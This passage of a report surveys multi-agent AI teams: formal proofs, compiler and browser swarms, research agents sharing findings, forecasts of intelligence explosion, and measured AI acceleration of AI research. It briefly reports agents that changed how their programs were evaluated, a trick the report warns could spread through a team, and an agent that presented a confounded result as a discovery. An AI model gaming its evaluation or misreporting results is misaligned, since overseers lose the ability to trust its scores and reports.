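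Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short bogus proof that stable versions of Lean accepted until a recent patch. Anthropic had also run its September proof through nanoda, a separately written version of the part of Lean that checks proofs. This is a sensible precaution, though Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share mistakes.

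### Compilers and browsers

Software engineers usually have to rely on tests, which cover only some of the situations a program will meet. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing to produce 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for three types of processor.

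The agents worked without active human intervention. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* reports that they worked for about two weeks and attributes their ability to work that long to keeping the state of the work in the code repository, builds and test results. An agent in a new session could therefore see what already worked without remembering earlier sessions.

A compiler is unusually well suited to this because many existing programs can serve as tests, and established compilers show how those programs should behave. Building Linux is a demanding test because the kernel is so large, but a compiler that passes it can still miscompile other programs or produce slow code.

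Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had its agents build a web browser from scratch, a task with a less clear standard of success. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin calls the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". The result resembles that of the swarms that merged their code but built poor games. Tests can check whether a page loads, but not whether people will like using the browser.

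Cursor later had a swarm rebuild the database program SQLite from only its documentation, a task its earlier swarm had struggled with. Success is easier to measure on this task because the documentation describes how the program should behave and testers can compare the rebuilt version with the original. But even a perfect copy would be weak evidence that a swarm can design a good new product.

For ordinary software, a single agent may be the better choice, as it was in most of Vals AI's comparisons, but some practitioners prefer teams. In *The Sol/Fable Leap*, the developer wrenchatwork rebuilt a customer-support agent and a sports-analysis system with a mixed group of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and found that they coordinated well with very little setup. But wrenchatwork also worked about 100 hours and sent more than 2,000 prompts in July. If all those prompts fell within those hours,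 that is about one every three minutes, so much of the coordination may have come from the developer.

### Which jobs people still did

In the formalization projects, Lean did much of the checking that human reviewers usually do. Nobody had to decide which agent to trust, or read 13 million lines looking for a gap like the one in Wiles's first version. The agents could also build on a proof without understanding it, which is rarely safe with a proof on paper.

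The shared records replaced some of the work of a project manager by showing who was doing what, which tasks were finished and what could start next. In smaller experiments, agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks too early because they lacked this information or ignored it. Ordinary developers can now use similar records. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes a shared task list that lets agents claim tasks and makes each task available once the work it depends on is done.

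People still chose the goals, defined success, noticed when a project was in trouble and changed how it worked. Anthropic's researchers moved the agents to Prove2Me after the first attempts failed, and Axiom's staff deleted the misleading proofs and split the tasks again. The November team ran without a researcher's guidance, but people had already designed its tools, given it a hierarchy and replaced the overloaded shared machine.

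Mathematicians had also done much of the planning years earlier. All three formalizations began with a published argument that was at least mostly right, so the agents knew roughly which steps would lead to the theorem. A team looking for a proof that nobody has found has no list of 60 statements to start from, and may spend most of its time on ideas that turn out to be wrong.

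## Research agents that share their findings

When agents search for something new, their developer can let them share their findings, or keep them apart and take the best result at the end. A shared discovery saves the other agents work, but it can also lead them all into the same dead end.

### Teams with a shared directory

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared the two options directly. They started several copies of a model at once with identical instructions, no leader and no roles. Each agent had its own context and a private folder, and all could write to a shared log and scoreboard. Before starting work, each agent had to claim an approach that no other agent had claimed. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it still had to keep some variation of its own.

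The teams worked on three kinds of task. The first, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal players must discover by playing. In the packing task, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and the score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. In the third task, agents write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy.

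| Task | Communicating agents | Best of the same number of independent agents |
|:--|:--|:--|
| Games solved, three agents | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| Games solved, five agents | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| Packing score, 60 agents alone or in teams of three | 0.945 | 0.883 |
| Size of digit program, four agents | 1,957 bytes | 3,160 bytes |

On the games, it took 13 independent agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five. The figure of 33 is shaky because most of the 25 games were too hard for the agents, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of five solved only four games even once. On two of those four, the published rates imply that single agents won just once in 64 attempts at each game. If they had won twice on each, about 21 independent agents would have matched the team. But on another game, single agents failed all 64 times and teams of five succeeded 65% of the time, a difference that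 is hard to attribute to luck.

The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. The extra tokens don't explain the teams' advantage, because the larger groups of independent agents that matched them used about four to five times as many tokens as the teams. On two games where communication had helped, Park and colleagues also gave a single agent the whole action budget of a team of five. It never solved the first game and solved the second at most 10% of the time, compared with 15% and 65% for the team. The researchers deliberately chose an older model because newer ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now do well on these games.

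In the best packing run, the agents built on each other's ideas. One agent noticed that its methods left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill, and proposed putting each piece where it would touch as many occupied squares as possible. Its own program was too slow to benefit much. A second agent implemented the idea from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every way of turning a piece. A third also counted contact with the walls of the box, so that pieces fitted snugly into the corners.

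Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents developed the digit program in a similar way over 96 hours. One agent found a design that reuses the same small set of filters nine times instead of storing nine sets, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Each agent then worked on a different part. Near the end, one agent had a version of 1,993 bytes, larger than the team's best of 1,970. It combined this version with another agent's final layer and got the size down to 1,959 bytes.

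The smallest human-written program that Park and colleagues knew of is 2,461 bytes. The agents' version gets 99.41% of the 10,000 test images right, one image more than required, and the agents could submit many versions. The last few bytes of savings may therefore be partly due to luck with those particular images, but luck can't explain a gap of 1,200 bytes.

### How sharing saves time

Suppose a problem requires two discoveries, one after the other. Agent A needs one hour for the first and six for the second, while agent B needs five hours for the first and two for the second. Working alone, each takes seven hours. If they share their findings, A makes the first discovery after one hour and B makes the second two hours later, so they finish in three hours.

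Independent agents succeed only if one of them gets through every step quickly. A team needs only one quick agent at each step, and it can be a different one each time. If a problem takes m discoveries and each agent makes them at an average rate of λ per hour, a team of k agents needs on average

m / (kλ)

hours. This assumes that everyone can recognise a discovery at once and that the agents go on searching in different ways. If they all start doing the same thing, k agents are no faster than one.

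The second assumption makes a huge difference. Take five agents and a problem that requires ten discoveries, each of which takes one agent an hour on average. In this model, their chances of finishing within five hours are:

| How the five agents work | Chance of finishing |
|:--|:--|
| Separately | 15% |
| Sharing, with five different searches | Over 99.9% |
| Sharing, with only two different searches | 54% |
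| Sharing, with all five doing the same search | 3% |

Agents that share their findings can therefore do much better than agents that work separately, but they can also do worse. If the problem takes only one discovery, sharing can't help, because the agents have nothing to pass on until one of them has solved it.

### When agents did better alone

In Park and colleagues' experiments, independent agents led at first, until each had produced about 400,000 tokens on the games and for about an hour on the digit program. Five agents that had to split one agent's action budget did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. Kim and colleagues' teams had only a few thousand tokens per attempt, which may be one reason so many did badly.

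Independent agents also did slightly better than a team on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line jobs. One agent succeeded 52.5% of the time, a team of two 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents 62.4%. The result is closer to a tie than a win for the independent agents, because they led the team by only about one and a half jobs, and the official grader gave them an advantage by checking both of their results but only one from the team.

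On these jobs, agents often can't tell which of two unfinished solutions is better. One job was to set up a mailing list. The test the agents could run checked whether people could subscribe, but the official grader also checked whether announcements arrived and whether people could unsubscribe. An agent that passed the first test might still have had most of the work left to do. In the packing task, by contrast, the agents get a score after every attempt.

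Even with a score, sharing doesn't always produce a better final result. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), agents that shared knowledge improved their programs faster and had higher average scores, but their best programs were not significantly better than those of agents working separately. A company that will use only the best program would gain some time from sharing, but perhaps nothing else. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), groups of four agents sped up programs for graphics chips. Sharing alone beat independent work in five of seven comparisons, and sharing combined with specialised roles won all seven, cutting running times by 1.9 to 27.5%.

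Scores can also mislead a whole team. Some of the programs in *The Agentic Scientist* had changed the way they were evaluated, and the researchers had to find and exclude them by hand. If agents copy whatever scores highest, one agent's trick can quickly spread to the others.

### Idea basins

Lattimer and colleagues use the term "idea basin" for a line of reasoning that agents settle into and don't leave. They designed their mathematical prover to escape these basins. It first explores alternative lines of reasoning, and then a team checks each promising answer. This phased organisation solved 78% of their hard problems, compared with 57% for a team of four and 35% for independent agents.

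The order makes sense, because a team that starts by perfecting its first good idea may never look for a second. However, the three scores don't show how much of the gain came from exploring and how much from checking. The independent agents' low score suggests that keeping copies apart isn't enough to make them explore, since they tend to have the same ideas.

*The Interaction Tax* (2026) looked for the point at which agents converge. On a problem named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, a diverse group of agents scored well after a round in which they only criticised each other's work. Their score collapsed in the next round, when they read each other's full solutions. This is only weak evidence for exchanging criticism before solutions, because it relies heavily on one problem. Diversity raised scores by 0.188 across all three problems in the study, but without the Erdős problem the effect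 was 0.014, indistinguishable from zero. Park and colleagues' agents read each other's results all the time and still improved, perhaps because they had a reliable score and instructions to keep some variation.

Other developers try to preserve variety through the instructions. The mathematics paper *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026) includes a prompt for a lead agent that can use up to 64 other agents. The lead agent must not tell most of them which approach it currently favours. It also keeps a list of approaches, grouped by the underlying mathematical idea rather than by how the agents describe them, and moves some agents to neglected ideas if too many pursue the same one. These precautions are sensible, but a single successful prompt can't show which of them mattered.

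*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) describes a more drastic approach, in which the system periodically discards the agents' sessions and the search history and keeps only the best candidate. Emptying an agent's context leaves it no old reasoning to fall back into, whereas a human research group can't forget its favourite theory on command. Combining forgetting with communication between agents gave the best results on all four tasks, up to 15% better than parallel agents with the same budget. The drawback is that the agents may repeat failed experiments.

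### A research group that reorganises itself

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of failures. It usually has nine agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments and six other agents run them. The agents criticise proposals on a forum before using computing time on them, and every agent can see all the results and a list of dead ends. After several experiments without progress, such as ten in a row, the agents return to discussion and may form new teams around other ideas.

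Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a single agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model. Each experiment is a five-minute training run, scored by how well the resulting model predicts text. AutoScientists took 34 experiments to reach a score that Autoresearch reached after 65.

Both systems then started from a model that AutoScientists had already improved, with the same list of dead ends. AutoScientists accepted seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while Autoresearch, the single agent, accepted none in 100. One of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting point, but the others included changing the order of two operations, which Autoresearch had never proposed. Autoresearch kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

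This comparison of a team with one agent can't show whether the team needed to communicate. Another test checked this by removing parts of the system one at a time. The independent agents in the last column couldn't see each other's results or a shared record. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

| Task | Full system | No feedback between agents | Fixed teams | Independent agents |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|:--|
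| Predicting a heart risk of drugs | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Signals between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Binding of drugs to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

The full system won every time, but sharing alone didn't guarantee an advantage. On the first task, independent agents beat both incomplete teams in the table, and on the last they tied with the fixed teams. A developer who copies only part of such a system may get worse results than a few independent agents would.

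Gao and colleagues gave AutoScientists and Autoresearch the same number of experiments, but AutoScientists used more tokens. Using more tokens is a reasonable trade when each experiment ties up an expensive machine for days, but less so when experiments are nearly free and tokens are the main cost.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Searching for security flaws differs from improving one program because finding one flaw doesn't usually make the next easier to find. In Anthropic's search, the 45 communicating agents used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents used 6.5 million to find 21, or about 310,000 per flaw. Communication therefore seems to have made the search three times as efficient.

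Most of this advantage disappears when the comparison covers only the code both groups searched, because about half of the flaws the team found were in other code. The team did better mainly because it could choose where to look, and a developer could let separate agents do the same.

The team still missed some flaws that the independent agents found, so someone who wants to find as many as possible should probably use both methods.

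### Choosing what to study

In nearly all of these experiments, people decided what the agents should look for and how to measure it. Agents do much worse when they have to design the research themselves, at least in an experiment that Karpathy ran in early 2026. The blog post *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* reports that he gave eight agents, four running Claude and four running OpenAI's Codex, a GPU each. They had to remove one component from nanochat, his small language model, without making the model worse. He tried having them work as separate researchers and having a chief scientist direct junior researchers.

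Running the experiments in parallel worked well, but the experiments were poor. The agents tried variations that made little sense, left out strong baselines for comparison and didn't control for computing time. One reported as a discovery that a larger network predicted text better, but a larger network that trains for longer almost always does. Karpathy called the agents "very good at implementing any given well-scoped and described idea" but found that they didn't come up with good ideas of their own.

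Karpathy's own Autoresearch program did much better soon afterwards on the same kind of model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to a standard level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. The benchmark's fixed five-minute runs guard against the mistake about larger networks, since a larger network processes less text in that time, so Karpathy had in effect done part of the experimental design when he chose the score.

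Agents have since become much better at this kind of scored search. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 unsupervised runs by 18 models on a similar training problem. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1%. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy predicting that AI companies will have swarms of agents tune small models and test the most promising ideas on larger ones. People would "(optionally)" contribute at the edges.

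That prediction is plausible for tuning, but the gains from tuning shrink over time. *MLE Agents* (2026), which describes agents that improve recommendation systems, reports diminishing returns within each campaign and concludes that further progress requires new kinds of hypotheses, not just more attempts. People still set the objective, check that the score reflects what they want, and decide what to deploy.

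People also made many of the choices in the largest search so far, in which OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and used Codex to pass insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the success doesn't show that 10,000 were needed. *Avalon-M1* also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, where scores rose with diminishing gains as teams grew from one agent to a hundred.

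Some open problems don't need a large group of agents. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including complete solutions to about 63% of those. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, far too little to run 10,000 agents. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model could fail on most of them and still produce hundreds of results. Mathematicians had also already judged these questions worth asking.

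Researchers are now giving agents more choice over what they work on. In Wesley (2026), *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, agents running models from different companies chose their own directions within a common goal and wrote papers for each other. They obtained new results on five problems, with theorems that explain why some of their constructions work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chooses the research question. It sends its five best candidates to another agent for criticism without its own scores and ranking, so the critic can't simply agree with its favourite. However, the critic can't run a test, because no program can measure whether a question is worth two months of work.

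## How forecasts of automated research count copies

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company can have as many researchers as its chips can run. Those researchers may find ways to run more copies on the same chips, and the extra copies may speed up research again. Forecasters who study this loop need a rule for estimating the rate of progress from the number of copies. Multiplying one agent's output by the number of agents would overstate progress, because agents repeat each other's ideas and wait for each other's results.

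### Stepping on toes

The usual rule comes from economics. In a 1995 model of economic growth, Charles Jones allowed for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If two laboratories make the same discovery in the same month, the world has gained only one discovery. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. In models of this kind, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

L^λ / A^β

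where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ is the parallelisation exponent. If it is 1, a thousand researchers achieve a thousand times as much as one. Any lower value discounts them:

| Exponent | 10 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as | 1,000,000 copies count as |
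|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 | about 31,600 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 63 |

A figure of 32 means that 1,000 copies get as much done in a day as one copy would in 32 days.

The discount doesn't apply to speed, because an agent that thinks ten times as fast doesn't duplicate its own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a researcher whom AI speeds up tenfold to someone in a "time warp bubble" who lives through ten days for every day outside, rather than to a team of ten. To match that speedup, a company would need about 22 times as many people if the exponent is 0.75, and 100 times as many if it is 0.5.

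### Copies in the Forethought model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled the loop for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine that AI automates all research on AI software while the amount of hardware stays the same. The number of copies enters at two points, the moment of automation and every later improvement in software:

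1. Automation multiplies the pace of research by some initial factor, partly because the company can suddenly run many more researchers.
2. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research work.
3. The exponent discounts this, so research output rises by a factor of only 2^λ.
4. Ideas have meanwhile become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β.

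Forecasters often combine the exponents λ and β into one number, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, until software approaches its limits.

A forum post about the paper, also called *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives an example. An explosion might start with 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people, and end with 30 million that are much more capable and think 120 times as fast. The thousandfold increase in copies counts as 178-fold at an exponent of 0.75 and 32-fold at 0.5, while the fourfold increase in speed counts in full. The post calls the model "extremely basic". Davidson's earlier model of AI takeoff used an exponent of 0.7, so doubling the workforce multiplies output by 1.6. The newer model has a separate parameter for diminishing returns to parallel labour.

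A made-up example shows how much this parameter matters. Suppose r is 1.2, software used to double in efficiency once a year, and automation multiplies the number of workers by 1,000. At the old pace, a millionfold improvement (20 doublings) would take 20 years. After automation, it would take:

| Exponent | Initial speed-up | Time for a millionfold improvement |
|:--|:--|:--|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 days |
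| 0.75 | 178 | 20 days |
| 0.5 | 32 | Under 5 months |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 22 months |

These times are unrealistic because the calculation ignores the computing power that experiments need and any limit to how good software can get. But they differ by a factor of more than 200, even though r is the same in every row. In this model, r determines whether progress accelerates at all, and λ strongly affects whether anyone has time to react.

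### Copies in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, takes a more detailed approach. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates writing code from deciding what to study. Roughly, it works like this:

1. The modellers estimate what share of coding tasks AI can do, and combine the work of AI and human coders into one figure for coding labour.
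2. They take the square root of the increase in labour, which amounts to an exponent of 0.5. For example, their median estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI made labour 1.8 times as plentiful, which counts as working 1.34 times as fast.
3. They combine the result with the computing power available for experiments. If computing power is scarce, extra coders add little.
4. They multiply the amount of experimentation by "research taste", meaning how good the researchers are at choosing experiments and learning from them.
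5. The product drives software progress, which becomes harder as software improves.

Extra copies matter less in this model than in Forethought's, because a million coders still have to share the same chips for their experiments. The fastest takeoffs usually depend on AI's research taste improving faster than ideas get harder to find. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the December 2025 version gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding. He raised this to 30% after considering what the model leaves out.

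The modellers say that only some of their parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Their new model put fully automated coding three to five years later than their previous one, which they attribute more to changes in how they modelled automated research than to new evidence. In a later version, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating how far away fully automated coding is, one based on how much AI already speeds up research and the other on AI companies' revenue, but neither measures the exponent.

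### Why history doesn't settle the exponent

Forecasters can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software improved 1.2 times as fast as effort grew, r is about 1.2. That history fits both λ = 0.6 with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.25, but the two pairs imply very different rates of software progress once the number of workers jumps a thousandfold.

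There may be no fixed exponent. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that any constant exponent implies that technology could advance arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds.

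Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line or software for coordinating agent teams, raise the ceiling. If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. He says the value of the relevant parameter has "barely been studied".

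His argument is persuasive about the very long run, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is close. A company might be able to use a million agents productively before reaching it, or only a few hundred.

### Why copies might do better than people

The best argument for a high exponent is that human research teams have problems that copies would avoid. Nick Bostrom discussed some of these problems in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he used "collective superintelligence" to mean a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Software minds suit such a group because their owner can duplicate them quickly, they can share memories, and copies with the same goal avoid many of the conflicts that make human organisations inefficient. Bostrom thought collective intelligence works best on problems that split into parts which members can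 solve in parallel and verify independently. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean fits this description closely.

In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to companies. A company can't duplicate an outstanding human engineer, and when she leaves, it loses much of what she knows. An AI company could make as many copies of its best engineer as it had chips to run, and each would have everything the original had learned on the job. It could also copy whole teams that work well together, or have copies of a chief executive monitor decisions throughout the firm.

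In Anthropic's proof project, one agent finished a step in two hours because it had done the hard part days earlier. By forking that agent's context, a developer could have put copies with the same experience on every related step, without hiring anyone or spending months on training. Trammell adds that the copies presumably won't leave to start competing companies.

When a laboratory doubles its staff, it usually has to hire some people who are less able than those it already has, so part of the fall in output per person may come from lower ability rather than duplicated work. Copies of an agent are all equally able, so an exponent estimated from human laboratories could be too low for them.

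But once the copies start learning different things, they have to exchange files and messages like any other agents. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together when machines replace humans. That jump would raise research output at every team size, but adding researchers to an already very large team would still add little.

### Why copies might do worse

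Copies of a model share its blind spots. The average of a thousand estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 is only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones, and copies searching for ideas may overlap in a similar way. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since they can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain. Assigning personas to copies hasn't achieved this, though using different models sometimes has.

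Some steps also have to happen in order. A training run includes calculations that need the results of earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make each experiment finish sooner. A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that even storing every possible version of a model with ten trillion one-bit weights would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

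Computing power for experiments may be an even tighter limit, because agents and their experiments use the same chips. Cotra uses a simple rule in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If compute stays fixed, quadrupling labour only doubles progress. This square root applies on top of the parallelisation exponent. At an exponent of 0.5, a thousand copies count as 32 workers, which makes progress only 5.6 times as fast. At 0.75, progress is 13 times as fast.

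Allowing for compute can change whether an intelligence explosion is forecast. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, it reduces the estimated returns to research about threefold, to below the level at which progress accelerates without more hardware. But a company with very many agents and few chips could choose research that needs more thought and fewer experiments, which Lifland gives as one reason takeoff might be faster than in his model.

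The last problem is judgment. When Karpathy let eight agents design their own research, they carried out experiments well but chose poor ones, and repeating a poor experiment doesn't improve it. Agents' judgment may be getting better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If this trend continues, weak judgment will lower the exponent only temporarily, whereas the need to wait for experiments will remain however good the agents are.

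### What the team experiments can contribute

Suppose a team of n agents makes progress S times as fast as one agent. The exponent for that team is then

λ = log S / log n

If 100 agents are ten times as fast as one, the exponent is 0.5. Most of the experiments on team size can't be used to estimate the exponent this way.

For human teams, the closest evidence comes from the records of open-source projects. Scholtes and colleagues found that output per developer fell by about 22% when a team doubled in size. Total output then rises by a factor of 2 × 0.78 = 1.56, which means it grows as team size to the power of 0.64. Sornette and colleagues found the opposite, that output per developer rises with team size, which would give an exponent above 1. Neither group's count of output measures new ideas well.

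Most controlled experiments on agents used small teams and short tasks. Amdahl's law shows why one can't extrapolate from these. If 95% of a job can be done in parallel, five workers finish it 4.2 times as fast as one, which gives an exponent of 0.89. A thousand workers finish it only 19.6 times as fast, which gives 0.43. Someone who measured the team of five and applied its exponent to a thousand workers would expect a speed-up of about 450 times.

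Short tasks differ from research in other ways too. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave a team 20 known subtasks, and every finished subtask was useful. Researchers don't start with a list of subtasks, and much of their work leads nowhere. A short task also ends before agents can benefit from what they learned or run out of good ideas. How agents work together can matter as much as how many there are. In experiments by Park and colleagues, three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 separate ones. A single exponent for "AI agents" would average over differences of this size.

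Trammell suggests a better experiment, in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. This separates the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas running out. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much they help. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, with teams of one to a hundred agents, resemble the first half of this experiment, and their diminishing gains suggest an exponent below 1. The tests don't show what would happen over six months or with a hundred thousand agents.

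### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

AI companies already use large numbers of agents in their own research, so their records might be more informative than any experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

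Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff had done each task, and a separate Claude model rated how much AI had contributed. Using Claude to rate its own contribution is not ideal, but the method may be consistent from month to month, which makes the rise more believable than the exact level.

The share of tasks that AI does is also hard to convert into research speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share also doesn't indicate how many AI copies did the work.

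*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports, citing the company's securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Research almost certainly did not speed up by that much. A July note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists some possible reasons why code output might grow faster than research. AI may use more than twice as much code as a person for the same job. Much of the extra code may also do things that people previously didn't think worth doing, and may have perhaps only 5 to 20% of the value of normal code. Researchers may also write some of it for fun.

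METR tried to measure progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

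Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Counting the extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

Forecasters also disagree about how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. The AI Futures Project's figure in the table comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), which also discusses Anthropic's estimate. The last two columns show the increase in the number of workers that would produce each speed-up.

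| Source | Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | More workers, at 0.75 | More workers, at 0.5 |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| METR note | 3.5 times | 5 times | 12 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 9 times | 25 times |
| AI Futures Model | 8 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 times | 6 to 19 times | 16 to 81 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 137 times | 1,600 times |

These sources don't all define the speed-up in quite the same way, but forecasters who agree that progress has doubled could still differ a hundredfold or more about how many extra workers would have the same effect.

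Cotra thinks Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, which is close to the 12 times that staff informally report. Even if she is right, the exponent can't be calculated from the speed-up alone. A tenfold speed-up would imply an exponent of 0.5 if each researcher used 100 agents as able as herself, and 0.33 if she used 1,000. But today's agents are better than people at some parts of research and worse at others, so nobody can yet say how many workers one agent is equivalent to, even before any discount.

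*When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that there was not enough evidence to forecast how automated AI research will develop. The evidence has since improved, but it still depends mostly on what companies choose to release.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think such forecasts leave out what happens after the research. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs much sooner, but patients still wait years for clinical trials, so a thousand copies of a chemist would lengthen the queue of untested drugs. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such limits as permanent, and want researchers to ask how institutions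 could test drugs faster.

Their argument applies less directly to research inside an AI company, which can test a new model without a clinical trial and reorganise itself within weeks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But people are still involved, and The Next Web reported in June that human review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If review is a tenth of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast, whatever the exponent. A company can exceed that limit by reviewing less, but the extra speed would not come from better teamwork.

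Kapoor and colleagues' second objection bears more closely on the forecasts. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, and most tests of automated research use the first kind. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's estimate of a doubled pace also relies heavily on well-defined tasks. A forecaster could therefore reasonably use a high exponent for work such as speeding up a program, where a score identifies the best of a thousand attempts. The exponent would be much lower for choosing a research programme, because somebody still has to judge which proposals are good.

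## Overseeing teams of agents

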